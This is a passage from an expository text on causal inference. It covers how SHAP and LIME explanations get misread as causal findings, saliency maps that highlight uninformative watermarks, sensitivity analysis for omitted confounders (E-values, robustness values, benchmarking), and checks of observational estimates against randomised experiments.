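Researchers often treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It judged that 42.5% of them used an explanation of a model as evidence about the relationship between the features and the real outcome. A typical claim is that a positive SHAP value means a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

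To find out how much this matters, they simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, one for each combination of three levels of four properties: the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the number of curved effects and the number of interactions. For each data set, they searched several families of models and explained the most accurate model.

They scored the explanations on direction and strength. For direction, they changed one feature at a time and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. The score is the share of checks that agreed, so guessing would give about 0.5. For strength, they calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP rankings from the fitted model and from the true equation. This is fairer than comparing against raw coefficients, because the spread of each feature affects both SHAP rankings.

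On average, both scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME at recovering the direction of effects. But the scores were much lower on some data sets. In the worst cases, the strength score for SHAP fell to about 0.5, as did the direction score for LIME, which is no better than guessing.

More accurate models had better explanations. Each increase of 5 percentage points in accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in the direction score for SHAP. But high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. Ragodos and colleagues compared the ten best models for each data set, which were all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, and found that a feature's rank could differ sharply between them. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlated features, curved effects and interactions all went with worse scores.

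They propose using this disagreement as a warning. Across the 81 data sets, the similarity of the ten models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the strength score, so when the models agreed, the ranking was usually close to the true one. The correlation with the direction score was only 0.33. Agreement between the models' predictions hardly helped identify good rankings, with a correlation of 0.09. Averaging the SHAP values of the ten models improved the direction scores slightly but did not eliminate the bad cases.

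The warning is useful for a problem like ad spend, where one accurate model might use ad spend and another might use monthly usage. It would not detect a missing confounder. The models in these simulations had every feature that affected the outcome, so the 0.79 is not evidence about data sets with omitted variables. In the renewal simulation, any accurate model has to learn that customers with large discounts renew less often, so ten such models would agree on the wrong sign.

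Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, then testing them with causal inference methods. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to pick out promising features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a version of random forests designed for that purpose.

### Salient but uninformative image features

An image classifier's features are pixels, and an importance map shows how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. People use these maps to look for shortcuts. In a well-known 2019 case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly in pictures of one class, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map would highlight a watermark only if it was informative.

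They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative by itself. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and applied five methods for making importance maps, including a form of SHAP.

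The networks trained with the informative watermark did rely on it. Their AUC was 0.92 on images similar to the training images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The maps barely reflected this difference. For all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the test image had a watermark, and about the average when it did not. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar maps.

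Part of the explanation is that several of these methods roughly multiply the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's numerical value. The watermark brightened the area, and brighter pixels had larger values. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that darker pixels had larger values, the networks were about as accurate as before, but for three of the five methods the watermark now mostly lowered the area's importance.

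A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to the brightness channel in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test image. Some of the importance given to uninformative watermarks is correct, because networks that had never seen a watermark were less accurate on images that had one, so the watermark did affect their predictions. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also need to detect them to subtract them from the picture, which would make the watermarks suppressors. A more serious problem is that the maps hardly distinguished between a watermark that served as a shortcut and one that didn't. The fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 showed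 the shortcut far more clearly than any map.

The study used one standard type of network and the default settings of each method, so other combinations might do better. It also controlled only the watermark and the brightness, and the methods may have assigned as much importance or more to the cats and dogs themselves.

### What simulations cannot show

A simulation can prove that a method sometimes fails and help explain why, but it cannot show how often the method fails in practice, which depends on how often real data resemble the simulated data. In the renewal simulation, the estimated effect of discounts has the wrong sign because the code sets the coefficient on need for the product to 0.18. With a coefficient of 0.005, the bias would be smaller than the true effect, and a large enough sample would give the right sign. Dillon and colleagues chose 0.18 to illustrate a problem, not to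 estimate how strongly need affects renewals at any real company.

Averages over many simulations have the same limitation. Ragodos and colleagues selected the grid of settings for their 81 data sets, which are not a sample of the problems that business researchers study. Including more data sets with strong correlations would have lowered the average scores.

Good results are equally hard to transfer to real data. Dillon and colleagues could confirm from their own code that the controls for ad spend were sufficient. A real company would have to ask its marketing staff how they set the budget, and might still not learn about every influence on it.

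## How strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result

An analyst who suspects a confounder is missing can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion, even though they can't remove its bias. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It treats unconfoundedness as a question of degree rather than a yes-or-no assumption, and people who know the subject may be able to judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

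### Smoking and the hypothetical gene

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, after adjusting for many other differences. As Peng Ding recounts in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might both lead people to smoke and give them cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how strong such a gene would have to be to explain the association.

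Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by R. A share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry it. Smokers would then get cancer more often by a factor of

[1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)].

This ratio stays below p₁/p₀ however large R is, so the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain a ninefold risk. The ratio also cannot exceed R, so the gene would have to raise the risk at least ninefold. Cornfield and colleagues rejected this kind of explanation because "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

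Even a gene that meets both conditions may not fully explain the association. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), Ding and Tyler VanderWeele use an early study with a risk ratio of 10.73. Suppose the gene multiplies the risk by 10.73 and is 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It explains the most if every smoker carries it. Smokers' risk is then 10.73 times that of people without the gene, and non-smokers' average risk is 1 + 9.73/10.73 = 1.91 times. The gene alone would produce a risk ratio of 10.73/1.91 = 5.63, so smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91.

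If both of the gene's ratios equal E, the same calculation gives a maximum of E²/(2E − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving for E gives the E-value,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value is about 21 for the early smoking study. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives an example with a more ordinary risk ratio of 3.6, for which the E-value is 6.66.

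### Partial R² in linear regression

In a linear regression, an analyst could guess the two parts of the bias γδ. But the guesses depend on the omitted variable's units, and a variable such as political attitudes has no natural unit. Guessing is also hard when there are several omitted variables. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, solve both problems by measuring the confounder's strength with partial R². This is the share of one variable's remaining variation that another explains, after accounting for the controls.

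The notation is the same as for double machine learning, with D for the treatment, X for the controls and U for whatever is missing. Let R²_D be the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that U explains, given the controls. Let R²_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U explains, given the controls and the treatment. With r_D and r_Y for the corresponding correlations,

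γ = r_Y × SD(Y|D,X) / SD(U|D,X)

δ = r_D × SD(U|X) / SD(D|X),

where SD(A|B) is the standard deviation of what is left of A after regressing it on B. Holding D fixed as well as X shrinks the standard deviation of U by a factor of √(1 − R²_D). When we multiply γ by δ, the units of U therefore cancel:

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × SD(Y|D,X) / SD(D|X).

The final ratio equals the standard error of the treatment's coefficient times √df, where df is the degrees of freedom (the number of cases minus the number of coefficients), so a reader can do the calculation from a published table. With several omitted variables, or ones with nonlinear effects, the formula gives an upper limit on the bias.

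Cinelli and Hazlett apply it to a survey of refugees from Darfur, the region of Sudan where attacks by the government and an allied militia killed an estimated 200,000 people. Among people of the same village and gender, with other characteristics held fixed, those who were injured in an attack scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. Attackers had little information about individuals, so who got hurt within a village was arguably close to random. But a critic might suspect that people in the centre of a village were hit more often and also held different views.

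The robustness value is the smallest partial R² with both treatment and outcome at which an omitted variable could reduce the estimate to zero. If both shares equal RV, the bias equals the estimate when

RV² / (1 − RV) = f², where f = t/√df

and t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The solution is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

In the Darfur regression, t is 4.18 and df is 783, so f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A confounder that explains less than 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes cannot account for the whole estimate. A confounder that explains 7.6% of the remaining variation in both could make the estimate statistically insignificant.

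A larger sample would not make the estimate more robust in this sense. With a hundred times as many refugees and the same association, t and √df would both be about ten times as large, so the robustness value would still be about 13.9%.

### The general formula

Chernozhukov and colleagues, in *Long Story Short*, extend the approach to flexible models and to many kinds of average effect. Let g be the best prediction of the outcome from D, X and U, and g_s the best prediction without U. They also define weights, α, that give the effect as θ = E[Yα]. In the partially linear model, α is the part of the treatment that X and U do not predict, divided by that part's variance. The short version, α_s, uses X alone in place of X and U.

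The long and short effects are then θ = E[gα] and θ_s = E[g_s α_s]. Write g as g_s + (g − g_s) and α as α_s + (α − α_s), and multiply out. The errors that come from leaving out U are uncorrelated with everything the short model could have used, so the cross terms average zero. What remains is

θ − θ_s = E[(g − g_s)(α − α_s)].

This is the covariance between an error in predicting the outcome and an error in the weights. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so its size can also be written as

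|θ − θ_s| = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S.

The table describes the factors for the partially linear model and gives their values for the discount records, where the omitted variable is customers' need for the product.

| Factor | Meaning | Can the analyst estimate it? | Discount records |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | √(remaining variance of the outcome / remaining variance of the treatment), without U | Yes | √(0.23/0.25) = 0.959 |
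| C_Y | √R²_Y, from U's power to predict the outcome | No | √0.174 = 0.417 |
| C_D | √(R²_D / (1 − R²_D)), from U's power to predict the treatment | No | √(0.36/0.64) = 0.75 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two errors | No | 1 |

When need is not recorded, the remaining variance of renewal is 0.23 and that of the discount is 0.25. Recording need would lower them to 0.19 and 0.16, so R²_Y is 0.04/0.23 = 17.4% and R²_D is 0.09/0.25 = 36%. The product of the four factors is 0.30, which equals the 30-point gap between the short estimate of −20 and the true effect of +10.

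A company that had never recorded need would know only S. Suppose its sales managers were confident that no omitted variable could explain more than 17.4% of the remaining variation in renewals or 36% of the remaining variation in discounts. Since ρ is at most 1, the bias would be at most 30 points, and the effect would lie between −50 and +10. If the managers had guessed 10% for both, the largest bias would be √(0.1 × 0.1/0.9) × 0.959, or 10.1 points, and the range would be −30.1 to −9.9, which excludes the true effect.

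S is smaller when the controls explain more of the outcome, because less is left for a confounder to explain. It is larger when they explain more of the treatment, which is the bias amplification described earlier.

A confounder, however strong, causes bias only if its effects on the treatment and outcome are correlated. The factor ρ accounts for this. In the earlier example with D = U² and Y = θD + U, U explains all the remaining variation in both, but the error in predicting the outcome depends on U and the error in predicting the treatment depends on U². These are uncorrelated, so ρ is zero. (The formula needs a little independent noise in D to keep C_D finite, but ρ is still zero with the noise.)

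For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment in a fully flexible model, R²_D is defined slightly differently, based on how much U would raise the average precision (1 divided by the variance) of the treatment's prediction. Double machine learning provides estimates of θ_s and S, and confidence limits for the bounds.

### Comparing the missing variable with measured ones

A robustness value rules out a confounder as the full explanation for an estimate only when the shares of variation the confounder explains in the treatment and in the outcome are both below that value. If one share is above it and the other below, the analyst has to put both into the formula. For the discount estimate of −20 points, the robustness value is 18.8%. Need explains only 17.4% of the remaining variation in renewals, but it explains 36% of the variation in discounts, and together these associations more than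 account for the estimate.

Few people have a feeling for whether 5% or 15% is a lot. Benchmarking replaces the absolute judgement with a relative one, such as that nothing missing predicts the treatment and the outcome better than income does. The analyst drops income from the data, refits the models and records how much explanatory power they lose. If income has a partial R² of R²_j with the treatment, given the other controls, then a confounder k times as strong has

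R²_D = k × R²_j / (1 − R²_j).

A similar formula gives R²_Y. Some analysts skip these formulas and use income's own partial R² values. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, their software guide, that this shortcut can seriously underestimate the bias. Income and the missing confounder both affect the treatment, which makes the treatment a collider. Omitting the confounder therefore distorts the association between income and the outcome when the treatment is held fixed.

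For Darfur, Cinelli and Hazlett chose gender as the benchmark. The militia singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest predictor of who was harmed within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 1% of the remaining variation in injury and 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes. Adjusting for it would leave at least 77% of the estimate. Adjusting for a confounder three times as strong would leave at least 32%, though the result might no longer be statistically significant.

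### Pension plans and financial assets

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the general method to the effect of 401(k) eligibility on a household's financial assets, using the survey data described earlier. With random forests as the helper models, the partially linear version of double machine learning gave an estimate of $9,002, with a standard error of $1,394. The robustness value was 5.4% after allowing for sampling error.

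Chernozhukov and colleagues worried mainly that firms differ in unrecorded ways. Many employers match part of what their workers pay into the plan, up to 5% of salary. The researchers assumed that omitted firm characteristics explain as much variation in assets as three years of the maximum match would. That would add 3 percentage points to the 28% that the model explained, so R²_Y is 0.03/0.72, or about 4%. They also assumed that these characteristics would add 2.5 points to the 11.4% of variation in eligibility that the controls explained, so R²_D is 0.025/0.886, or about 3%.

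Their results imply that S is about $121,000, so the largest possible bias is about √0.04 × √0.03 × $121,000, or $4,200. The table compares this scenario with benchmarks. Its first row has the published dollar figures, and the figures in the other rows follow from the published strengths of the measured variables.

| Omitted variable | R²_Y | R²_D | Largest bias | Lowest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
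| Firm characteristics (matching scenario) | 4% | 3% | $4,196 | $4,808 |
| As strong as income | 14.5% | 4.7% | about $10,200 | about −$1,200 |
| A quarter as strong as income | 3.6% | 1.2% | about $2,500 | about $6,500 |
| As strong as having a private retirement account | 3.8% | 0.3% | about $1,300 | about $7,700 |
| As strong as having two earners | 2.1% | 0.7% | about $1,500 | about $7,500 |

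In the matching scenario, the lower confidence limit was $2,497. The fully flexible model gave a smaller estimate of $7,949 and a lower confidence limit of $1,383, so the effect stayed positive there too. The result was less secure for the second-lowest of four income groups, where the bounds extended slightly below zero.

Only a confounder about as strong as income could eliminate the effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider such a confounder implausible because it is hard to imagine a firm characteristic that matters more for job choice than pay. This argument is reasonable for firms, but a critic could answer that the missing variable might be a trait of workers, such as a taste for saving. The critic would then have to argue that this trait is nearly as important as income.

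These bounds assume that ρ is 1, the worst case. Leaving out income changed the estimate by $3,349, about a third of the largest change a variable of that strength could cause. None of the measured variables examined had a correlation above ½ in absolute value. If the same is true of the omitted variable, the lower confidence limit in the matching scenario rises to about $4,600.

### A benchmark that was slightly too weak

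Nobody knows the true effect of 401(k) eligibility, so we cannot tell from that application whether its benchmarks were strong enough. Bach and colleagues test such benchmarks on simulated data modelled on their case at Booking.com, where customer loyalty may confound the effect of booking an extra on further room bookings.

| Quantity | Effect on further bookings |
|---|---|
| Estimate, assuming no missing confounder | 0.123 |
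| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 0.107 to 0.139 |
| Bounds with a confounder as strong as the membership variables | 0.084 to 0.162 |
| The same bounds, allowing for sampling error | 0.071 to 0.176 |
| True effect in the simulation | 0.070 |

The robustness value was 5.4%, or 4.8% after allowing for sampling error. Bach and colleagues chose the membership variables as the benchmark because those variables resemble loyalty. The benchmark gave an R²_Y of 11% and an R²_D of only 0.3%.

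The analysis was better at establishing that the effect is positive than at estimating its size. The ordinary estimate was about 75% too high, and its confidence interval excluded the true effect by a wide margin. The benchmarked interval came much closer but still missed it by 0.001.

Bach and colleagues point out that the lower limit of 0.071 is closer to the truth than the ordinary estimate, but this is partly because the limit includes an allowance for sampling error. Without that allowance, the lower bound is 0.084. If the estimate stayed the same and the sample grew, the limit would move up towards 0.084, further from the true effect. The benchmark allows for a bias of 0.039, but the estimate differs from the true effect by 0.053. To cover that gap, R²_D would have had to be roughly 0.55% instead of 0.3%. Anyone's judgement about customer loyalty is unlikely to be precise enough to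 distinguish those two values.

One simulated data set is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. Chance may have made the estimate too high, but if the benchmark were exactly right, a miss like this would happen in slightly less than 5% of samples. The example does show that a measured variable can be too weak a benchmark even when it is chosen for its similarity to the missing one. The range from a benchmark depends on an assumption about the omitted variable's strength, so it isn't a 95% interval for the causal effect.

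The choice of benchmark also affected the company's real analysis, where the lower bound became negative when the team used all the loyalty measures together as a benchmark. The data scientists and their colleagues judged that scenario implausibly strong and concluded the effect was fairly robust. They may have been right, but their conclusion depends on that judgement. A pre-analysis plan fixed the sample and the definitions of treatment and outcome. Choosing the benchmark in advance as well would make it harder to reject one because of its result.

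### Objections to the bounds

Critics can object that sensitivity analysis only replaces one untestable assumption with another. An analyst who wants a result to survive can pick a weak benchmark, and no one can tell from the data that it is weak. But the analysis makes the disagreement more specific, because a critic has to name a variable and argue that it could be as strong as income or gender, rather than just say that something might be missing. Researchers have been slow to adopt the practice. Among political science articles published in three leading journals in 2017, Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 that clearly described a strategy for estimating causal effects without a randomised experiment. Only four of these included a formal sensitivity analysis.

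Another objection is that measured variables may be poor guides to unmeasured ones. People often measure what is easy to measure, and a variable may be missing because it is different from those. Poor measurement also weakens benchmarks, which would make results look more robust than they are. In *Bayesian Robustness Values for Modern Causal Panel Estimators via Riesz Representations*, Nakakita and Hoshino (2026) simulated covariates in which half the variation was noise. On the treatment side, the typical benchmark was only 81% as strong as it would have been with clean data. Nakakita and Hoshino recommend treating benchmarks as exploratory when they are too few, noisy or largely repeat one another.

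Chernozhukov and colleagues also estimated that a 1% higher petrol price reduces American households' petrol consumption by 0.7%, but the robustness value was only 1.9%. The survey recorded income only in brackets, and even this coarse measure explained about 15% of the remaining variation in price and 7% of the remaining variation in consumption. They conclude that income differences within the brackets could plausibly overturn the result, despite the 24 other controls.

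The bounds can also be too wide to be useful. If Chernozhukov and colleagues had kept the 3% limit for 401(k) eligibility but set no limit on how well the missing variable predicts assets, the possible bias would have been about $20,600, so the effect could have been anywhere from −$11,600 to $29,600. The Darfur estimate holds up better without such a limit. Even a confounder that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would have to explain 2.2% of the variation in injury to overturn the result, about twice as much as a confounder as strong as gender would explain.

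Wide bounds sometimes reflect the limits of the data rather than a defect of the method. When the residuals of treatment and outcome are normally distributed with constant variance, Chernozhukov and colleagues can construct a confounder that fits the observed data exactly and produces the largest bias the formula allows, so only further assumptions, such as a limit on ρ, could narrow the range. In other cases the formula is too cautious. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can allow effects beyond 100 percentage points, and the analyst can cut the range off there.

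More basically, the bounds assume that the long model would give the causal effect, so they don't protect against bad controls. In the breakfast example, a linear regression of diabetes on carbohydrate and blood glucose gives carbohydrate a robustness value of about 50%. This would count as extremely robust in any of the applications above, yet the true effect is zero. The error comes from including glucose, a collider, and no analysis of missing variables would reveal it.

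### Models based on odds ratios

An older family of methods limits how much a missing variable can change the odds of treatment. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, the analyst chooses a number Λ and assumes that, for every person, the odds of treatment given X and U are between 1/Λ and Λ times the odds given X alone. Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model instead limits the ratio of the odds of treatment for two people with the same measured characteristics.

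Half of all customers in the discount records got a discount, so the overall odds of getting one were 1. The odds were 80 to 20, or 4, among low-need customers and 1/4 among high-need customers. Λ is therefore 4, and the limit in Rosenbaum's model is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16.

Λ is attractive because a single value gives bounds on several kinds of effect. But it has to hold for even the most extreme person, while the bias depends on averages. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of a standard normal confounder U that multiplies the odds of treatment by e^(0.1U). Someone three standard deviations above the mean has odds only 1.35 times the usual, but because U has no maximum, Λ is infinite and the bounds are useless. In their own formula for the average effect, R²_D is about 0.25%, so the possible bias is small. They note that the same criticism applies to methods based on worst-case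 risk ratios, which include the E-value.

The example depends on the endless tails of the normal distribution. A confounder with only a few values, like need, has a finite Λ unless it completely determines the treatment for somebody. An analyst used to thinking in odds can also convert Λ into a limit for the general formula. For the partially linear model, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that

C_D² ≤ (Λ − 1)² / (4Λ).

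With Λ = 4 the limit is 9/16, exactly the value for need. They advise analysts who believe that Λ holds for every person to use the sharper bounds that others have derived for Tan's model, and other analysts to treat the conversion as a rough guide.

### Extensions

In 2025 and 2026 researchers adapted the general formula to other kinds of study. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to studies that compare how outcomes change over time in treated and untreated groups. In simulations that used the confounder's true strength, the confidence limits contained the true effect nearly as often as they should. This is good evidence for the formula and the estimation, but it doesn't show whether analysts can guess a confounder's strength accurately.

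In *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) study outcomes that are missing for some people, such as unreported wages. They conclude that only implausibly strong confounding would overturn their estimate of the US gender wage gap. Their bounds cover hidden influences on whose wages are observed, but assume that these influences are unrelated to the treatment after adjusting for the controls.

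Nakakita and Hoshino's version is for data that follow states or other units over time. They estimate that California's tobacco-control programme reduced cigarette consumption by 15.6 packs per person. The robustness value for reducing this estimate to zero was 5.4%, or 4.5% when they also allowed the method's weights to adjust. Even without an omitted variable, the estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 9.5 packs.

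## Comparisons with randomised experiments

Sensitivity analysis requires researchers to judge how strong a missing variable could be. They don't have to make that judgement in a randomised experiment, because they assign the treatment at random. They can also use an experiment's result to check what another method would have found without the experiment.

### Why randomisation removes the bias

Nothing about a person can affect a coin toss, so if a toss decides who gets the treatment, δ, the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the treatment, is zero apart from chance, and so is the bias γδ. This applies to every variable whose value was fixed before the toss, including those that nobody recorded or thought of.

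Suppose the company in the discount example tossed a coin for each of its 1,000 customers to decide who got a discount. About 65% of customers with a discount and 55% of those without one would renew, so a simple comparison would give roughly the correct effect of 10 points, even if the company had never recorded need. The two groups' shares of high-need customers would typically still differ by about 3.2 points by chance, which would shift the estimate by 50 × 0.032, or 1.6 points. The ordinary standard error, about 3.1 points here, includes this chance variation and shrinks as the number of customers grows.

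Randomisation protects against bias only when comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned. Bias can return if many customers in one group close their accounts before the company counts renewals, or if the analyst later compares only customers with equal usage. An experiment on discounts also doesn't measure the effects of the other features in a predictive model.

To grade an observational method, researchers keep the treated group from an experiment, set aside its control group, and estimate the effect using untreated people from elsewhere. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) calls this a within-study comparison. Since the treated group is the same in both estimates, its average outcome cancels:

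observational estimate − experimental estimate

= average outcome of the randomised controls − predicted average outcome of the treated group without treatment.

The difference measures how well the method predicts what would have happened to treated people without the treatment. Both terms on the second line include sampling error, so a difference in a single trial may be due to chance.

### LaLonde's job-training data

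The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. The National Supported Work programme provided up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and high-school dropouts, and its evaluators randomised who could take part. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), and applied the regression methods of the time.

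In the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. Estimates that used the survey groups for comparison were often large and negative, and they varied widely from one model to another. Imbens and Xu recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) that tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing between them. The groups were very different to begin with. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for men in the two surveys.

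In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba obtained more hopeful results, with estimates close to the experimental one. They used the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, and compared them only with survey members who had a similar predicted probability of being in the programme.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed this version of the data with a range of methods, including double machine learning. They ran each method on the full survey samples and again on samples trimmed to improve overlap. Trimming also removed some participants, which changed the experimental effect.

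| Comparison group | Experimental effect | Simple difference in earnings | Methods that adjust for the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the experiment |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Centred around the experiment |
| PSID, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Poor overlap explains much of the disagreement between methods, since the choice of estimator mattered much less after trimming. But methods that give similar estimates can still be wrong. With the trimmed PSID sample, all the estimates were negative, while the experimental estimate was small and positive, although the standard errors were large enough for chance to explain the gap.

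Missing variables are the more likely source of bias in LaLonde's original sample of men, which has no record of 1974 earnings. Even with good overlap, most estimates for these men were negative and did not match the experimental effect. For women, many methods came close to the experimental effect using PSID controls, though often with large standard errors.

Estimates for individuals can also be wrong when the average is correct. With the full CPS sample, one method's estimate of the average effect was close to the experimental one, but its estimates for participants with particular characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data.

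### Placebo tests

Without an experiment, an analyst can still run a placebo test, which estimates the treatment's "effect" on something it cannot have affected. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training began. They removed 1975 earnings and employment from the control variables and reran the same methods. The experimental data gave an effect near zero. With survey members as the comparison group, every method gave a large negative effect, even after trimming. Participants were already earning less than survey members who looked similar on the remaining control variables.

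The main estimate may be unbiased even if a placebo test fails, because the main analysis controls for 1975 earnings, and that may be enough to remove the difference. Several CPS estimates were close to the experimental effect despite the failed test. But an analyst without the experiment could not have known this, and the same warning would have been justified for the PSID data. Imbens and Xu suggest that the CPS results may have given researchers false confidence in modern methods.

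One example of a successful placebo test comes from a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that measured how prize money affected earnings. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat, probably because people bought different numbers of tickets and not everyone answered the survey. The data included six years of earlier earnings, and the placebo tests supported unconfoundedness. Passing these tests does not prove unconfoundedness, because a confounder that appeared just before the treatment would not have affected earlier earnings.

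### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde's data had few controls and small samples. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested double machine learning with far more controls and far larger samples. It analysed 663 advertising experiments that began on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020, each with at least a million users in its test group. Most experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

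In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned each user in the target audience to a test group or a control group. Users in the control group never saw the ad. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. To imitate an advertiser who had not run an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who did not. This comparison is confounded because people who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online, and because Facebook's ad auctions favour showing an ad to users who seem likely to respond.

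The researchers had over 5,000 features to adjust for these differences. The features included age, activity on Facebook, interests, Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond, and up to a month of earlier activity on the advertiser's site. The researchers used neural networks as the helper models for double machine learning. They also tried matching, in which they compared users with a similar predicted probability of seeing the ad.

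They report results as lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of an outcome among people who saw it. If 1% of those people would have bought the product without the ad and 1.2% bought it, the lift is 20%.

| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, matching | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
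| Middle step, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The last column shows the median size of the error in a single comparison. It is larger than the gap between the medians because the errors varied greatly and some were negative. For the 10% of early-step outcomes with the largest true lifts, the median lift was 235%, but a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were below −84% and another quarter were above 1,634%.

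Double machine learning came closer to the experimental estimate than the unadjusted comparison did in about four-fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the bias in more than half of cases. But its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in about three-quarters of cases. An advertiser who needs a lift of 10% to break even would lose money by relying on an estimated lift of 24% when the true lift is 5%.

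Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Whether a user sees an ad depends on an auction run at that moment, using constantly updated predictions and competing bids. Facebook does not usually keep this information for measuring ads later, so it was missing from the controls. Gordon and colleagues could not test this explanation directly, but they cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that had detailed bidding data and recovered an experimental effect with a different method.

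Overlap was probably a smaller problem, because chance affects whether similar users see an ad, for example through how far they scroll or whether the advertiser has used up its daily budget. However, errors tended to be larger when a higher share of the test group saw the ad, which left fewer people who hadn't seen it for comparison. Double machine learning usually did better than matching, but neither was reliable.

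The effects were also very small. The median effect on late-step outcomes was 0.02 percentage points, so a confounder that raised purchases by another 0.02 points would double the estimate.

To find out where the methods worked better, the researchers trained a random forest to predict the size of the error from each campaign's characteristics. The most important feature was whether the ads targeted new customers or people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were larger when the ads targeted people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. The researchers speculate that this is because these campaigns involve more confounding.

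### Job training with tax records

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) returned to LaLonde's subject in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, with much better data and much more success. They linked participants in 37 randomised trials of American job-training and employment programmes to income tax records covering 327 million adults. For each trial, they ignored the randomised control group and used double machine learning with boosted trees to predict what participants would have earned without the programme. They adjusted for variables including five years of earnings, industry of employment, family circumstances and neighbourhood.

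The table gives the estimated effect on annual earnings two to five years after enrolment for three of the programmes.

| Programme | Participants | Experiment | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up United | Disadvantaged young adults | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas | Unemployed and underemployed adults | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience | Welfare recipients | $2,004 | $1,913 |

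Across all 37 trials, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93, and double machine learning was lower by $569 on average. A joint test still rejected the hypothesis that it was unbiased in every trial. Chetty and colleagues therefore estimated how large the bias typically was, an approach that *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) had earlier applied to school programmes. The root mean squared difference between the two estimates was $2,333. After they subtracted the part due to sampling error, the typical bias was

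√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717.

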